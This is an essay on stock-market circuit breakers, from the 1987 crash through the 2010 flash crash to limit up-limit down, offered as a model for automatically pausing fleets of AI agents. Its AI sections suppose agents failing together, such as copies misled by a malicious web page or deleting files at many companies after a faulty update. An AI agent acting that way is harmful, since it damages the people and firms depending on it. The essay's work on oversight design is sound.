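# Stock-market circuit breakers as a model for pausing fleets of AI agents

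## The 1987 crash and the idea of a market-wide halt

A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading in all stocks and linked products when a broad share index falls by a set percentage. US exchanges adopted their first in 1988, after the crash of 19 October 1987, and regulators revised the system after the "flash crash" of May 2010. The rule applies to every trader at once, takes effect automatically, and has a threshold that everyone knows in advance. Those features make it a possible model for pausing large numbers of AI agents when many of them go wrong together.

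On that Monday in 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The broader S&P 500 fell 20.47%. *Stock Market Crash of 1987*, by Bernhardt and Eckblad, describes the Dow's loss as still the largest one-day decline in history; on the two worst days of October 1929, it fell 12.8% and 11.7%. President Reagan gave a commission sixty days to find out what had happened. The report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady report after the chairman, Nicholas Brady, put the loss over four trading days at almost $1 trillion. Yet only 3% of all publicly traded shares had changed hands. The slide began with ordinary bad news: a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than traders expected, and a bill in Congress to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. The Task Force therefore examined how trading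 worked to find out why the fall was so severe.

### The selling loop

An index future is a contract whose value follows a basket of stocks, such as the S&P 500. A fund that wants to reduce its exposure to the stock market can sell futures instead of several hundred separate stocks, which is quicker and cheaper and ties up less money as collateral. In 1987 the stocks traded mainly in New York and the futures mainly in Chicago, under different regulators. Index arbitrage kept the two prices close together. When futures fell below the value of the underlying stocks, arbitrageurs bought the futures, sold the stocks and kept the difference, and their trades closed the gap.

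Portfolio insurance was a trading rule, not an insurance policy. A computer model calculated how to split a portfolio between stocks and cash at each level of the market. As the market fell, the fund moved towards cash, usually by selling index futures. This roughly limits a single fund's losses, provided that somebody buys what it sells. By October 1987 the rule covered $60 to $90 billion of stock, an amount that had grown more than fourfold within the year. The Task Force found that pension funds which adopted it typically bought more stock than before, because they expected to be able to sell quickly if prices fell sharply.

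The loop starts when bad news lowers share prices. The insurance programs recompute their ratios and sell index futures, whatever the price. Futures drop below the value of the underlying stocks, so arbitrageurs buy futures and sell stocks, which spreads the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. This lowers share prices further, and the programs sell again.

A small example shows how much depends on the amount of money that follows the rule. According to the Task Force, a typical model sold more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. Suppose, then, that insured funds hold $60 billion of stock and sell 2% of it, or $1.2 billion, for each 1% that prices fall. Suppose also (this figure is pure invention) that every $2 billion of selling lowers prices by another 1%. Each 1% fall now produces a further 0.6%. If the news alone would justify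 a drop of 4%, the rounds go like this, with all falls measured against the starting price:

| Round | Fall in this round | Sales that follow | Total fall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The news | 4.00% | $4.80 billion | 4.00% |
| First | 2.40% | $2.88 billion | 6.40% |
| Second | 1.44% | $1.73 billion | 7.84% |
| Third | 0.86% | $1.04 billion | 8.70% |
| All later rounds | 1.30% | $1.56 billion | 10.00% |

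In general, the total fall is the first fall divided by (1 − g), where g is the further fall that each 1% produces. With $30 billion under the rule, g is 0.3 and the 4% drop ends at 5.7%. With $90 billion, g is 0.9 and the same news ends in a fall of 40%. At $100 billion, g is 1 and the successive falls add up without limit. Each fund behaves the same way in all three cases; only the number of funds changes. The arithmetic leaves out buyers who step in when shares look cheap, and traders who see forced sales coming and sell first, as many did in October 1987.

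By the close on Friday 16 October the market had lost about 10%. The Task Force estimated that the models required at least $12 billion of sales by then (the example reaches the same total because it uses the same inputs), but insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. On Monday insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of stock, a small fraction of what the formulas required. Those sales made up over 40% of the day's futures volume, excluding floor traders dealing for themselves, and three insurers accounted for $2.8 billion of them.

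*Stock Market Crashes*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston published in 1993, calls this loop the "Cascade Theory" and ranks it as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. Official bodies disagreed about how much of the crash the loop explains, according to *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks, thought that insurance selling had done damage in several ways, partly because other investors could not tell how much more was to come and held back from buying. An inquiry by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the S&P futures traded, called the selling significant but only one source among many. The acting head of the futures regulator said that the trading records did not fit a cascade.

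The Brady report itself contains some evidence for the sceptics' view. Among the large institutions in its sample, mutual funds sold more stock in New York that Monday ($2.2 billion) than portfolio insurers did ($1.7 billion). All twenty-three major world markets also fell sharply that month, and Hong Kong's fell furthest, which is hard to attribute to American pension funds. It therefore remains unclear whether the programs turned a modest decline into a crash. But it is fairly safe to say that a few institutions with similar formulas sold at the same time, without regard to price, in amounts that the market could not absorb.

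### The case for stopping everyone at once

The Task Force recommended price limits and trading halts that would apply together across stocks, futures and options. Its first argument, about credit, was that a halt gives firms time to settle up and find out who is still solvent. By Tuesday 20 October, the danger had spread from prices to payments. Futures traders must post extra collateral when their positions lose money, and Carlson reports that these demands at the Chicago clearinghouse were about ten times their usual size. Two New York investment banks waited until late in the afternoon for some $1.5 billion that the clearinghouse owed them. False rumours that the clearinghouse was failing drove traders away.

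A halt also gives buyers time to enter the market. A program can sell within seconds, but value investors need time to gather data and decide. If the exchange publishes the order imbalance during the halt, these investors learn that there is something to buy.

The last of the three arguments applies before any crash begins. On a normal day any one fund can sell a lot of stock quickly, and each fund plans on being able to, but they cannot all do so on the same day. The Task Force called this the "illusion of liquidity" and compared the sellers to a theatre audience running for an exit that is wide enough for only a few. If a published rule says that trading will stop, funds can plan for this limit in advance. A pension fund that knows it may be unable to sell on the worst day has less reason to buy heavily in the belief that a program will sell its stock in time.

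The Task Force's best illustration of why halts should be coordinated came on Tuesday morning. The New York Stock Exchange barred its member firms from using its automated order system for index arbitrage on their own account. That held back one kind of selling in New York, but it also removed the arbitrageurs who would have bought futures in Chicago, and futures fell 27% between 10:00 and 12:15. The Chicago exchanges then suspended trading. While the futures market was shut, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After the futures market reopened shortly past 1:00, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. One morning is weak evidence about halts in general, and much else was happening, but it does show that a stop in one market can move the trouble to another.

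The main objection to a halt was that it traps sellers. Anyone who needs to sell or adjust a hedge is stuck with a position he does not want until trading resumes. On the Monday of the crash, the chairman of the SEC told reporters that at some point he would be interested in discussing a "very temporary" halt with the New York exchange. Traders heard about the remark shortly after 1:00. According to press accounts that Carlson cites, it set off rumours of a closure and further selling by people who feared that a halt would lock them in.

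The Task Force replied that halts in a violent market are inevitable. In October, the order system clogged, telephones jammed, market makers did not respond, and some stocks stopped trading. The Task Force argued that it was better to design halts beforehand than to leave them to "chaos and system failure". This is a good answer to the complaint that a halt takes away the freedom to sell, since many sellers had lost that freedom anyway. It is a weaker answer to the concern that expecting a halt encourages selling, because a trader who can still sell at 1:05 but expects to be unable to at 2:00 has a strong reason to sell immediately.

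The proposal had a mixed reception. John Phelan, chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, accepted much of the commission's analysis but did not endorse additional circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis*. Supporters disagreed about how often trading should halt. Gould (1988), in testimony that June, warned that narrow limits which shut the market frequently would be self-defeating. Robert Kirby, who had sat on the Brady commission, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility* for short halts after modest declines, so that traders would come to treat them as routine. The 1988 rule followed Gould's view. Staff of the Working Group, a committee of federal financial regulators, later described the rule's purpose as replacing ad hoc, destabilising halts with orderly ones, for use only in significant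 declines.

### From selling programs to AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It may send messages, change files, run code or place orders. A fleet is all running copies of one AI model or agent, whoever operates them. Concurrent harm is harm done by many copies during the same short period. An agent that deletes the wrong file once a week at each of a thousand companies does considerable damage over a year, but hardly any of it is concurrent. The harm would be concurrent, and would more closely resemble the crash of 19 October 1987, if the agent deleted files at all thousand companies within ten minutes of a faulty update.

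The comparison applies because many copies of one model can respond alike to the same input, as the selling programs did to falling prices. Copies of a model share the same trained parameters, so a message that misleads one has a fair chance of misleading the others. The comparison is imperfect because copies work with different instructions and tools, and their outputs are partly random. But the insurance programs also differed, since they came from several vendors and served clients with different needs, and they were still similar enough to sell together.

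A pension fund could satisfy itself that its own selling rule worked without learning how the market would behave when $60 billion was managed under the same rule. A company that tests a single AI agent has much the same problem. Even if a human reviewer can catch and undo one copy's mistakes within the hour, the test doesn't show that anyone could undo the mistakes ten thousand copies make in that hour.

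The comparison is weaker when agents do not affect one another. The selling programs in 1987 acted on each other through a shared price, and a trading halt interrupts that kind of loop. Agents may fail together merely because they all read the same malicious web page, in which case stopping half of them does not help the other half. If one agent's output becomes another's input, a similar loop is possible, and a pause might then prevent more harm than the stopped agents would have caused themselves.

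The question is whether an automatic pause, triggered by a measured quantity on terms fixed in advance, could limit concurrent harm in a fleet of AI agents. Part of the answer has to come from markets, where the record of past halts can be checked against what the Task Force hoped they would do. The rest depends on whether agents offer three things the exchanges could take for granted: a number as easy to read as a share index, an authority that can reach every copy, and a way of stopping that causes no damage itself.

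### Two other uses of the term

The term "circuit breaker" comes from electrical engineering, where a breaker cuts the current before an overload damages the line. Moser (1990), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared the electrical device with the market's and noted that engineers design a breaker around the uses they anticipate. When it trips, people who use the system in other ways lose that use, and the design may not account for their loss.

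Computing has since borrowed the term twice. In software engineering, a circuit breaker is a pattern for programs that depend on other programs. When a service keeps failing or timing out, the calling program stops sending it requests for a while, then sends a few as a test and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. This keeps a fault in one component from stalling everything that relies on it. Like the market rule, it has a threshold, a pause and a restart, but it normally governs the traffic between one caller and one service, and other callers may keep sending requests.

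In AI research, "circuit breaker" also refers to a training method. Developers train a model so that when its internal activity begins to resemble the activity that precedes harmful output, that activity is diverted and the harmful answer breaks down partway. The method works inside a model, on one response at a time. It has no timed pause or procedure for resuming, and it does not count how many other copies are misbehaving. Here, "circuit breaker" without a qualifier means the market-wide rule.

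## How the market-wide trigger works and how it was revised

US exchanges have kept the outline of their 1988 rule but changed almost every number in it. The New York Stock Exchange's version began as Rule 80B and is now Rule 7.12. Only a fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close can trigger it. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), a fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. stops trading for at least 15 minutes. A fall of 20% (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day. Levels 1 and 2 can each stop the market only once a day.

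Suppose the S&P 500 closed yesterday at 6,000. Each day the exchanges convert the percentages into index levels, so today's thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. At 11:00 the index falls to 5,580, and trading stops until at least 11:15. The index recovers to 5,700 by noon, then falls back to 5,580 at 1:00. Trading continues, because the market has already had its Level 1 halt today. The next halt comes only if the index falls another 6.5%, to 5,220. If it first reaches that level at 3:26, trading continues until the normal close at 4:00. If the index closes at 5,200, tomorrow's thresholds are calculated from that close, and Level 1 becomes 4,836.

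Because the count restarts each day, slow declines don't trigger a halt. A market that lost 6.9% on each of three days would end 19% lower without one. This fits the rule's purpose, since traders have the nights in between to reassess.

### How the halt reaches every venue

Connault (2020), writing for the exchange IEX, traced the chain of messages behind a halt. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the index once a second. The value goes to two central data processors, which combine prices from all the exchanges into public feeds. When the index crosses a threshold, the processors alert the exchanges. Each company's listing exchange then stops trading in that company's shares and sends the processors a halt message for each stock. The processors pass these messages to the remaining exchanges, which then stop trading too.

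Relaying the halt through the listing exchange adds a short delay. On 9 March 2020, during the first market-wide halt since 1997, NYSE Arca matched a 100-share trade in eBay more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, eBay's listing exchange, had stopped. Connault considered the arrangement a bit wasteful but largely harmless.

The halt also covers trading away from the exchanges. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, suspends such trading and rejects any report of a trade executed during the halt, according to CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020). NYSE's options exchanges also stop, and they cancel any trade executed after the trigger. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange halts its futures on US share indices. These futures resume when stocks do, not after a set time of their own, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. This should keep New York and Chicago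 from stopping and restarting separately, as they did on the Tuesday after the 1987 crash.

The index itself is less reliable. The S&P 500 uses each stock's latest trade, or the previous close if the stock has not yet traded that day. Some New York openings involve manual work and take several minutes. On 9 March 2020, SPY, a fund that tracks the index, opened more than 7% down, while the official index was down only 3.6%. Two seconds later, only 200 of the 369 New York-listed companies in the index had traded. The index crossed the threshold at 9:34:13, but Connault estimates that an index built from current values would have crossed it at 9:30:01. The official figure was least accurate when prices were moving fastest, though a four-minute delay may not matter much before a 15-minute halt.

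### Restarting at one price

A reopening auction collects orders during the halt and restarts trading at one price. Suppose buyers want 400 shares at up to $50, 300 more at up to $49 and 500 more at up to $48. Sellers offer 200 shares at $47 or above, 500 more at $48 or above and 600 more at $50 or above.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
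| $50 | 400 | 1,300 | 400 |
| $49 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| $48 | 1,200 | 700 | 700 |
| $47 | 1,200 | 200 | 200 |

The auction settles at $49, the only one of these prices at which buy and sell orders match exactly. Everyone who bid $49 or more buys at $49, and everyone willing to accept $49 or less sells at $49. In ordinary trading, a seller in a hurry takes whatever bids are available, and each sale can lower the price for the next. The auction instead matches a hurried seller's order against all the bids collected over 15 minutes.

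Real order books look much the same. Just before Nasdaq reopened QQQ, a large index fund, on 9 March 2020, the highest bid was $205 and the lowest offer was $187, so continuous trading would have matched those two orders immediately. Connault counted roughly 25,000 shares to buy and 25,000 to sell that overlapped around $193.

A halt lasts at least fifteen minutes, and stocks then reopen one by one. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the market maker responsible for a stock can run its reopening auction by hand, which may take longer. NYSE Arca's electronic auctions accept only a price within preset limits. If the orders do not produce such a price, the exchange widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. Other exchanges wait for the listing exchange to reopen each stock. An NYSE-listed stock that is still halted at 3:50 p.m. stays halted until the closing auction.

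Some evidence suggests that traders respond when an exchange publishes its order imbalance, as the Brady Task Force had hoped. On 9 March, Nasdaq published its first imbalance figures ten minutes into the halt, and new orders on Nasdaq peaked then. By September of that year, Nasdaq's procedure was to publish them for the full 15 minutes, according to CTA Plan. But exchanges distribute these figures through their own data feeds. The public feed carries almost no live updates during a halt, so investors who rely on it learn little from the pause.

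### Thresholds that went stale

The first version of the rule set its thresholds in Dow points. A fall of 250 points stopped trading for one hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. In 1988 these were declines of about 12% and 20%. Federal regulators expected quarterly reviews to keep the percentages roughly constant, but the exchanges did not change either threshold for more than eight years while the Dow climbed. The staff report of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) records that by July 1996 the thresholds equaled declines of only 4.5% and 7%. Regulators halved the length of the halts that month and urged the exchanges to raise the thresholds. Early in 1997 the exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points. The SEC approved the change but wanted the thresholds higher still.

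The rule first stopped trading on Monday 27 October 1997, after heavy falls in Asian markets. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.5%, from Friday's close of 7,715, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. Thresholds of 12% and 20% would have been about 926 and 1,543 points that day.

Trading resumed at 3:06. Half of the New York-traded stocks in the S&P 500 were trading again within two minutes and 90% within seven, faster than at the morning opening on 23 October, the staff's comparison day. But S&P 500 stocks then fell 0.10% a minute, compared with 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the halt. By 3:30 the Dow had reached the 550-point threshold for a one-hour halt. Only half an hour of the session was left, so the market closed for the day, down 7.2%. On Tuesday the Dow lost another 2.6% by 10:06 a.m., then rallied and closed 4.7% higher.

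Prices fell after the first stop and recovered after the second, but it is hard to credit the halts with either outcome, and the second also gave investors a whole night to think. The staff's main finding was that trading had not needed to stop. Brokers were not short of cash, order systems were keeping up, and most traders spent the 30 minutes waiting for trading to resume. The Dow had fallen as far on eleven earlier days since 1945. The first stop was therefore a false halt, one that starts when nothing harmful is under way.

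The early close could also have caused losses, because firms that hold options and futures rely on trading at the end of the day to adjust their hedges. The staff thought that some of these firms might have lost heavily if many contracts had expired on 27 October. They also suspected that fear of an early close sped up the final slide, though they could not prove this from one afternoon.

A companion rule in New York became outdated more visibly. The "collar" restricted index arbitrage whenever the Dow moved 50 points in a day; after a fall, for example, arbitrageurs could sell only on an uptick. Fifty points was between 2.3% and 2.7% of the index in 1988, but less than 0.7% by early 1998. The exchange told the SEC in 1991 that about two activations a month seemed normal, but by 1997 the collar took effect more than once per trading day on average. The exchange's original proposal had allowed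 it to adjust the threshold as the Dow rose, but it never did.

Any threshold set as a fixed count has this weakness. A rule that paused a fleet of AI agents after 500 failed actions in an hour might make sense at launch but trip on a normal afternoon once the fleet had grown tenfold. The exchanges' experience also suggests that being able to update the number is not enough. In April 1998 they switched to percentages, and the New York exchange began using a formula to recalculate the point values every quarter from the Dow's recent average.

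| Rule | Measure | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow, fixed points | 250 points: 1 hour | 400 points: 2 hours | None |
| 1996 | Dow, fixed points | 250 points: 30 minutes | 400 points: 1 hour | None |
| 1997 | Dow, fixed points | 350 points: 30 minutes | 550 points: 1 hour | None |
| 1998 | Dow, percentages converted to points each quarter | 10%: 1 hour before 2:00, 30 minutes from 2:00 to 2:30, no halt later | 20%: 2 hours before 1:00, 1 hour from 1:00 to 2:00, rest of the day later | 30%: rest of the day |
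| Present rule | S&P 500, percentages converted to points each day | 7%: 15 minutes before 3:25, no halt later | 13%: 15 minutes before 3:25, no halt later | 20%: rest of the day |

### The fall that the 1998 rule missed

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell 9.2%, short of the 10% threshold. Connault reports a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better. A lower threshold alone might not have produced one, because the crash began at about 2:30 p.m. From that time onwards, a 10% fall did not trigger a halt under the 1998 rule, which was designed to protect the closing auction.

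The SEC approved the present rule in May 2012, and it took effect in 2013. The rule lowered the thresholds and replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, which is broader and a better basis for coordinating halts with the futures market. It also shortened the halts, so the exchanges could move the afternoon cut-off to 3:25 and still leave time for a normal close.

Still, no broad index can detect every collapse. If companies that make up 6% of the S&P 500 by value lost everything within a minute, the index would fall by 6% without triggering a halt. The exchanges therefore also set separate limits on individual stocks. A fleet-wide error rate could hide a failing group of AI agents in the same way.

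The 7% figure does not come from a formula either. In 1998 regulators concluded that the 7.2% fall in the Dow the year before had not justified closing the market, yet in 2012 the SEC approved a first threshold of 7%. The first revision was mostly a response to a needless halt, and the second to the absence of a halt when one was needed. The present rule would not have stopped trading on the day of the 1997 halt, but only narrowly, because the S&P 500 lost 6.9% that day.

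### Outside regular hours

The market-wide rule operates only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., but prices move at other times. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a position paper from a trading firm, describes several episodes in March 2020 before the regular session opened. The main S&P 500 futures had fallen by 5%, the limit outside regular hours, and could not trade any lower. SPY had no such limit and kept falling until the two prices were more than 2% apart. SPY's share of trading in the two products rose from its usual 4% to about 20%. Each time the futures limit lifted, the futures dropped to SPY's level. Optiver has an interest in the issue because it trades these products and wants more freedom to hedge. But as in October 1987, a limit in one market moved trading to another that had none, and only some investors could follow.

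Optiver also proposed measuring the day's fall from the opening auction, with thresholds of perhaps 4%, 8% and 12%. On 16 March 2020 the market opened about 7% down and trading stopped immediately, so stocks went through two auctions in quick succession. The change would prevent that, but overnight losses would no longer count towards a halt.

Overnight losses may soon matter more. On 6 December 2026, Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and three smaller exchanges are due to begin overnight trading from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., according to CNA's *Wall Street's 23-hour trading day opens new opportunities for Asian investors*. US stocks will then trade 23 hours each weekday. Some smaller venues already offer overnight trading. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) cites an SEC staff estimate that overnight trading makes up about 0.9% of share volume and more than quadrupled in a year.

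For these overnight hours, regulators have approved a temporary safeguard that applies to each stock separately. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) bars most overnight trades more than 20% above or below recent prices. These price bands stay fixed all night, and hitting one does not automatically pause trading. A stock's listing exchange may halt it, and the stock then stays halted until the overnight session ends. Every stock could therefore fall by 19% overnight without an automatic halt, although a 7% fall in the index would halt all trading during the day. In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges call the bands a first phase and plan to use data from the new sessions to design a replacement.

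The market-wide rule is hard to extend to overnight trading. In *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading*, Griffiths (2025) points out that nobody publishes the S&P 500 at night and that most stocks hardly trade then. In April and May 2025, about 1,280 stocks traded on an average night, and the median one traded only 288 shares. A fund such as SPY could stand in for the index, but it might give false signals if it were thinly traded. Griffiths works for MEMX, one of the five exchanges. MEMX polled staff at more than 20 trading firms, and about 65% wanted market-wide halts outside regular hours.

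Longer hours also affect the existing 20% halt, which shuts the market "for the remainder of the trading day". Until now that has meant trading resumes at 4:00 the next morning. When the next trading day begins at 9:00 p.m., a market that shut at 3:00 p.m. could reopen six hours later, in its thinnest session. It might reopen without an auction, because Cboe (2026), which runs one of the five exchanges, will release overnight orders at 9:00 p.m. in the order they arrived. If the same wording applied overnight, a 20% fall at 1:00 a.m. on a Monday would keep the market shut for all of Monday's regular session. In the MEMX poll, 54% of respondents preferred to wait for the listing exchange's opening auction after a 20% halt, and 21% wanted trading to resume with the new trading day.

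## Halts for single stocks and single firms

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in one futures contract for five seconds at 2:45 p.m., and prices began to recover soon afterwards. No market-wide halt took effect during the crash. Regulators have since added halts for single stocks and tighter controls on single trading firms. These narrower stops can act sooner than a market-wide halt, and they inconvenience fewer people when they prove unnecessary. The drawback is that everyone else keeps trading, sometimes on prices that depended on whatever has just stopped.

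### A large sale in a thin market

The contract was the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 then worth about $50,000. The main account of the day is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

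Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled the market. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%, and standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its selling program was set to supply 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. The company had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

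The program sold faster when volume rose, as if higher volume meant that the market could absorb more. The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and seldom hold much. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They also passed contracts back and forth, which raised volume and sped up the selling program. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Because the program's sales were set at 9% of volume, that trading called for it to sell about 2,400 more contracts, although hardly any new buyers had appeared. Unlike the insurance programs of 1987, which sold more when prices fell, this one sold more when other programs traded with each other.

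The E-mini lost about 3% in the four minutes to 2:45 and another 1.7% in about the next fifteen seconds of heavy selling. Standing orders to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, said that sales of only 1,100 contracts, worth less than $60 million, then pushed the price down 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second.

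Researchers still disagree about how much blame the original seller deserves. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed. These firms and the smaller market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The paper also records a dispute about the selling program's orders. Nanex, a data vendor, argued that they never executed against waiting bids, while two other researchers found that half of them were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

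The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) noted that this trader and others had made hedges of similar size before. A sale of a size that the market had absorbed on an ordinary day did far more damage when buyers were scarce. A company that tests an AI agent only under normal conditions could miss the same kind of problem.

### The five-second pause

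CME's safeguard, Stop Logic, detects cascades of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Suppose the E-mini trades at 1,062, there are few buyers, and investors have placed stop-loss orders at 1,060, 1,058 and 1,056. The first sale could lower the price enough to trigger the second, and the second could trigger the third. If the chain would move the price outside a preset range, which was 6 points in either direction for the E-mini, Stop Logic pauses trading before the chain executes.

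The pause works like a very short market-wide halt and ends with a reopening auction. Its trigger depends on the effect that waiting orders are about to have, whereas an index threshold triggers a halt only after the index has fallen.

On 6 May E-mini trading stopped at 2:45:28 and resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied, then rose, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the plunge. The mutual fund's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, mostly into a rising market. The pause therefore didn't remove the seller who had started the trouble, and if it helped, it did so by giving buyers time to place orders.

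CME Group (2010) said that the pause ultimately led to the market's rally. The exchange had designed the safeguard and was urging regulators to require similar ones elsewhere, so it had an interest in showing that the pause worked. The joint report concluded more cautiously that a pause can be an effective way to let traders reassess and programs reset.

The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) pointed out that the pause began precisely when the E-mini hit its low of the day, but this timing is not strong evidence that the pause stopped the fall. Stop Logic takes effect when a price is collapsing, so its pauses will tend to come near a low whether they help or not. Buyers may have returned simply because futures had become 5% cheaper in under five minutes without any news to justify it. Without the pause, the fall might still have ended at 2:45:33, or it might have gone on for another 5%.

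A fair test would compare many pauses with similar falls in which trading continued. Some evidence for such a test exists, because Stop Logic had also paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, in conditions that the preliminary report calls similar. The single episode of 6 May does show that five seconds was long enough for traders' programs to respond, but it may be too short for people. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

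### When firms stopped separately

The recovery in futures did not protect individual stocks. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could find out why. At about 2:45 many of these systems paused together. Staff then had to work out whether the price data were faulty, whether their firm was still within its risk limits, and whether exchanges would later cancel some of the day's trades. Some firms returned with worse prices or smaller orders. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A significant number left the market completely.

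According to MarketWatch's summary of the joint report, a market can usually cope when one participant withdraws, but not when many withdraw at once. Some sell orders now met only "stub quotes", bids as low as one cent that market makers post to satisfy a duty to quote a price and do not expect anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the close. The damage was narrow, since more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But the firms that paused had protected themselves partly at the expense of customers who still needed to trade.

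Fitting every AI agent with its own automatic stop could cause similar trouble, even if each stop is reasonable by itself. If a thousand companies use agents to approve one another's deliveries, and a burst of odd data makes half of those agents stop, the other half may be left waiting for approvals that never come. The designer of a stop would also need to know what other people rely on the agent to do, and whether anything else can do it at short notice.

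Exchanges, too, acted separately in 2010. When a New York-listed stock moved sharply, the New York Stock Exchange slowed or paused its own trading to let more orders arrive, while other venues traded the stock as usual. According to the preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC, some people thought this made prices fall further because impatient sellers sent their orders to venues with fewer buyers. Others thought the delay attracted buyers, who absorbed some of the selling.

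Evidence from Europe suggests that a halt on one exchange can also reduce trading on exchanges that stay open. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) studied halts in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments between April and December 2016. When the main exchange for a stock halted trading, smaller venues stayed open, but activity on them fell drastically because investors waited for the main exchange's auction price. They call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. The effect depends on traders agreeing which price matters most, and AI agents may have no equivalent of a main exchange to wait for.

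### How limit up-limit down works

In June 2010 the SEC approved a pilot rule that paused trading in a stock on every US venue for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within the previous five. The pilot began with S&P 500 companies. Because the rule reacted to bad trades but did not prevent them, one absurd price could stop trading in a healthy stock.

Limit up-limit down, which the SEC approved in 2012 as a replacement, keeps a single stock's price inside a moving band and pauses trading if it stays at the edge. The procedure runs as follows:

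1. Average the stock's price over the preceding five minutes to obtain a reference price.
2. Set a band above and below the reference price. In their January 2020 description, Guillaumie and colleagues give widths of 5%, 10% or 20%, with a separate formula for the cheapest stocks. The bands were then twice as wide near the opening and the close.
3. Block any trade outside the band, but let trading inside it continue.
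4. If the best available price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, stop trading in the stock for five minutes.
5. Collect orders during the pause and reopen with an auction.

Suppose a large company's share has an average price of $40 at midday and a band of 5%, so it can trade between $38 and $42. Someone mistakenly enters an order to sell 50,000 shares at any price, when the only bids are for 10,000 shares at $39.50, 10,000 at $38.40 and 30,000 at $35. The first 20,000 shares sell. The rest cannot trade at $35, so they are offered at $38. Trading in the stock stops for five minutes unless, within 15 seconds, new buyers take those shares or the seller notices the mistake and cancels. Under the pilot rule, the last 30,000 shares could have sold at $35 before the pause.

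Because the reference price moves, the rule responds to the speed of a fall rather than its size. When a price falls steadily, its five-minute average lags about two and a half minutes behind, so a stock losing 1% a minute is only about 2.5% below its reference price, well inside a 5% band. It could lose 26% in half an hour without a pause. A steady fall would have to be about 2% a minute or faster to reach the edge of the band. The market-wide rule, by contrast, treats slow and fast declines within a day alike.

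A moving reference may be sensible for stocks, where a steady fall often reflects real news and gives buyers time to respond. In a fleet of AI agents, it would let a slowly rising error rate come to count as normal. Fast failures may also escape a halt. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that in a simulated market of AI trading agents, limit up-limit down paused trading in none of 300 runs with a fake headline.

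### Too many halts at once: 24 August 2015

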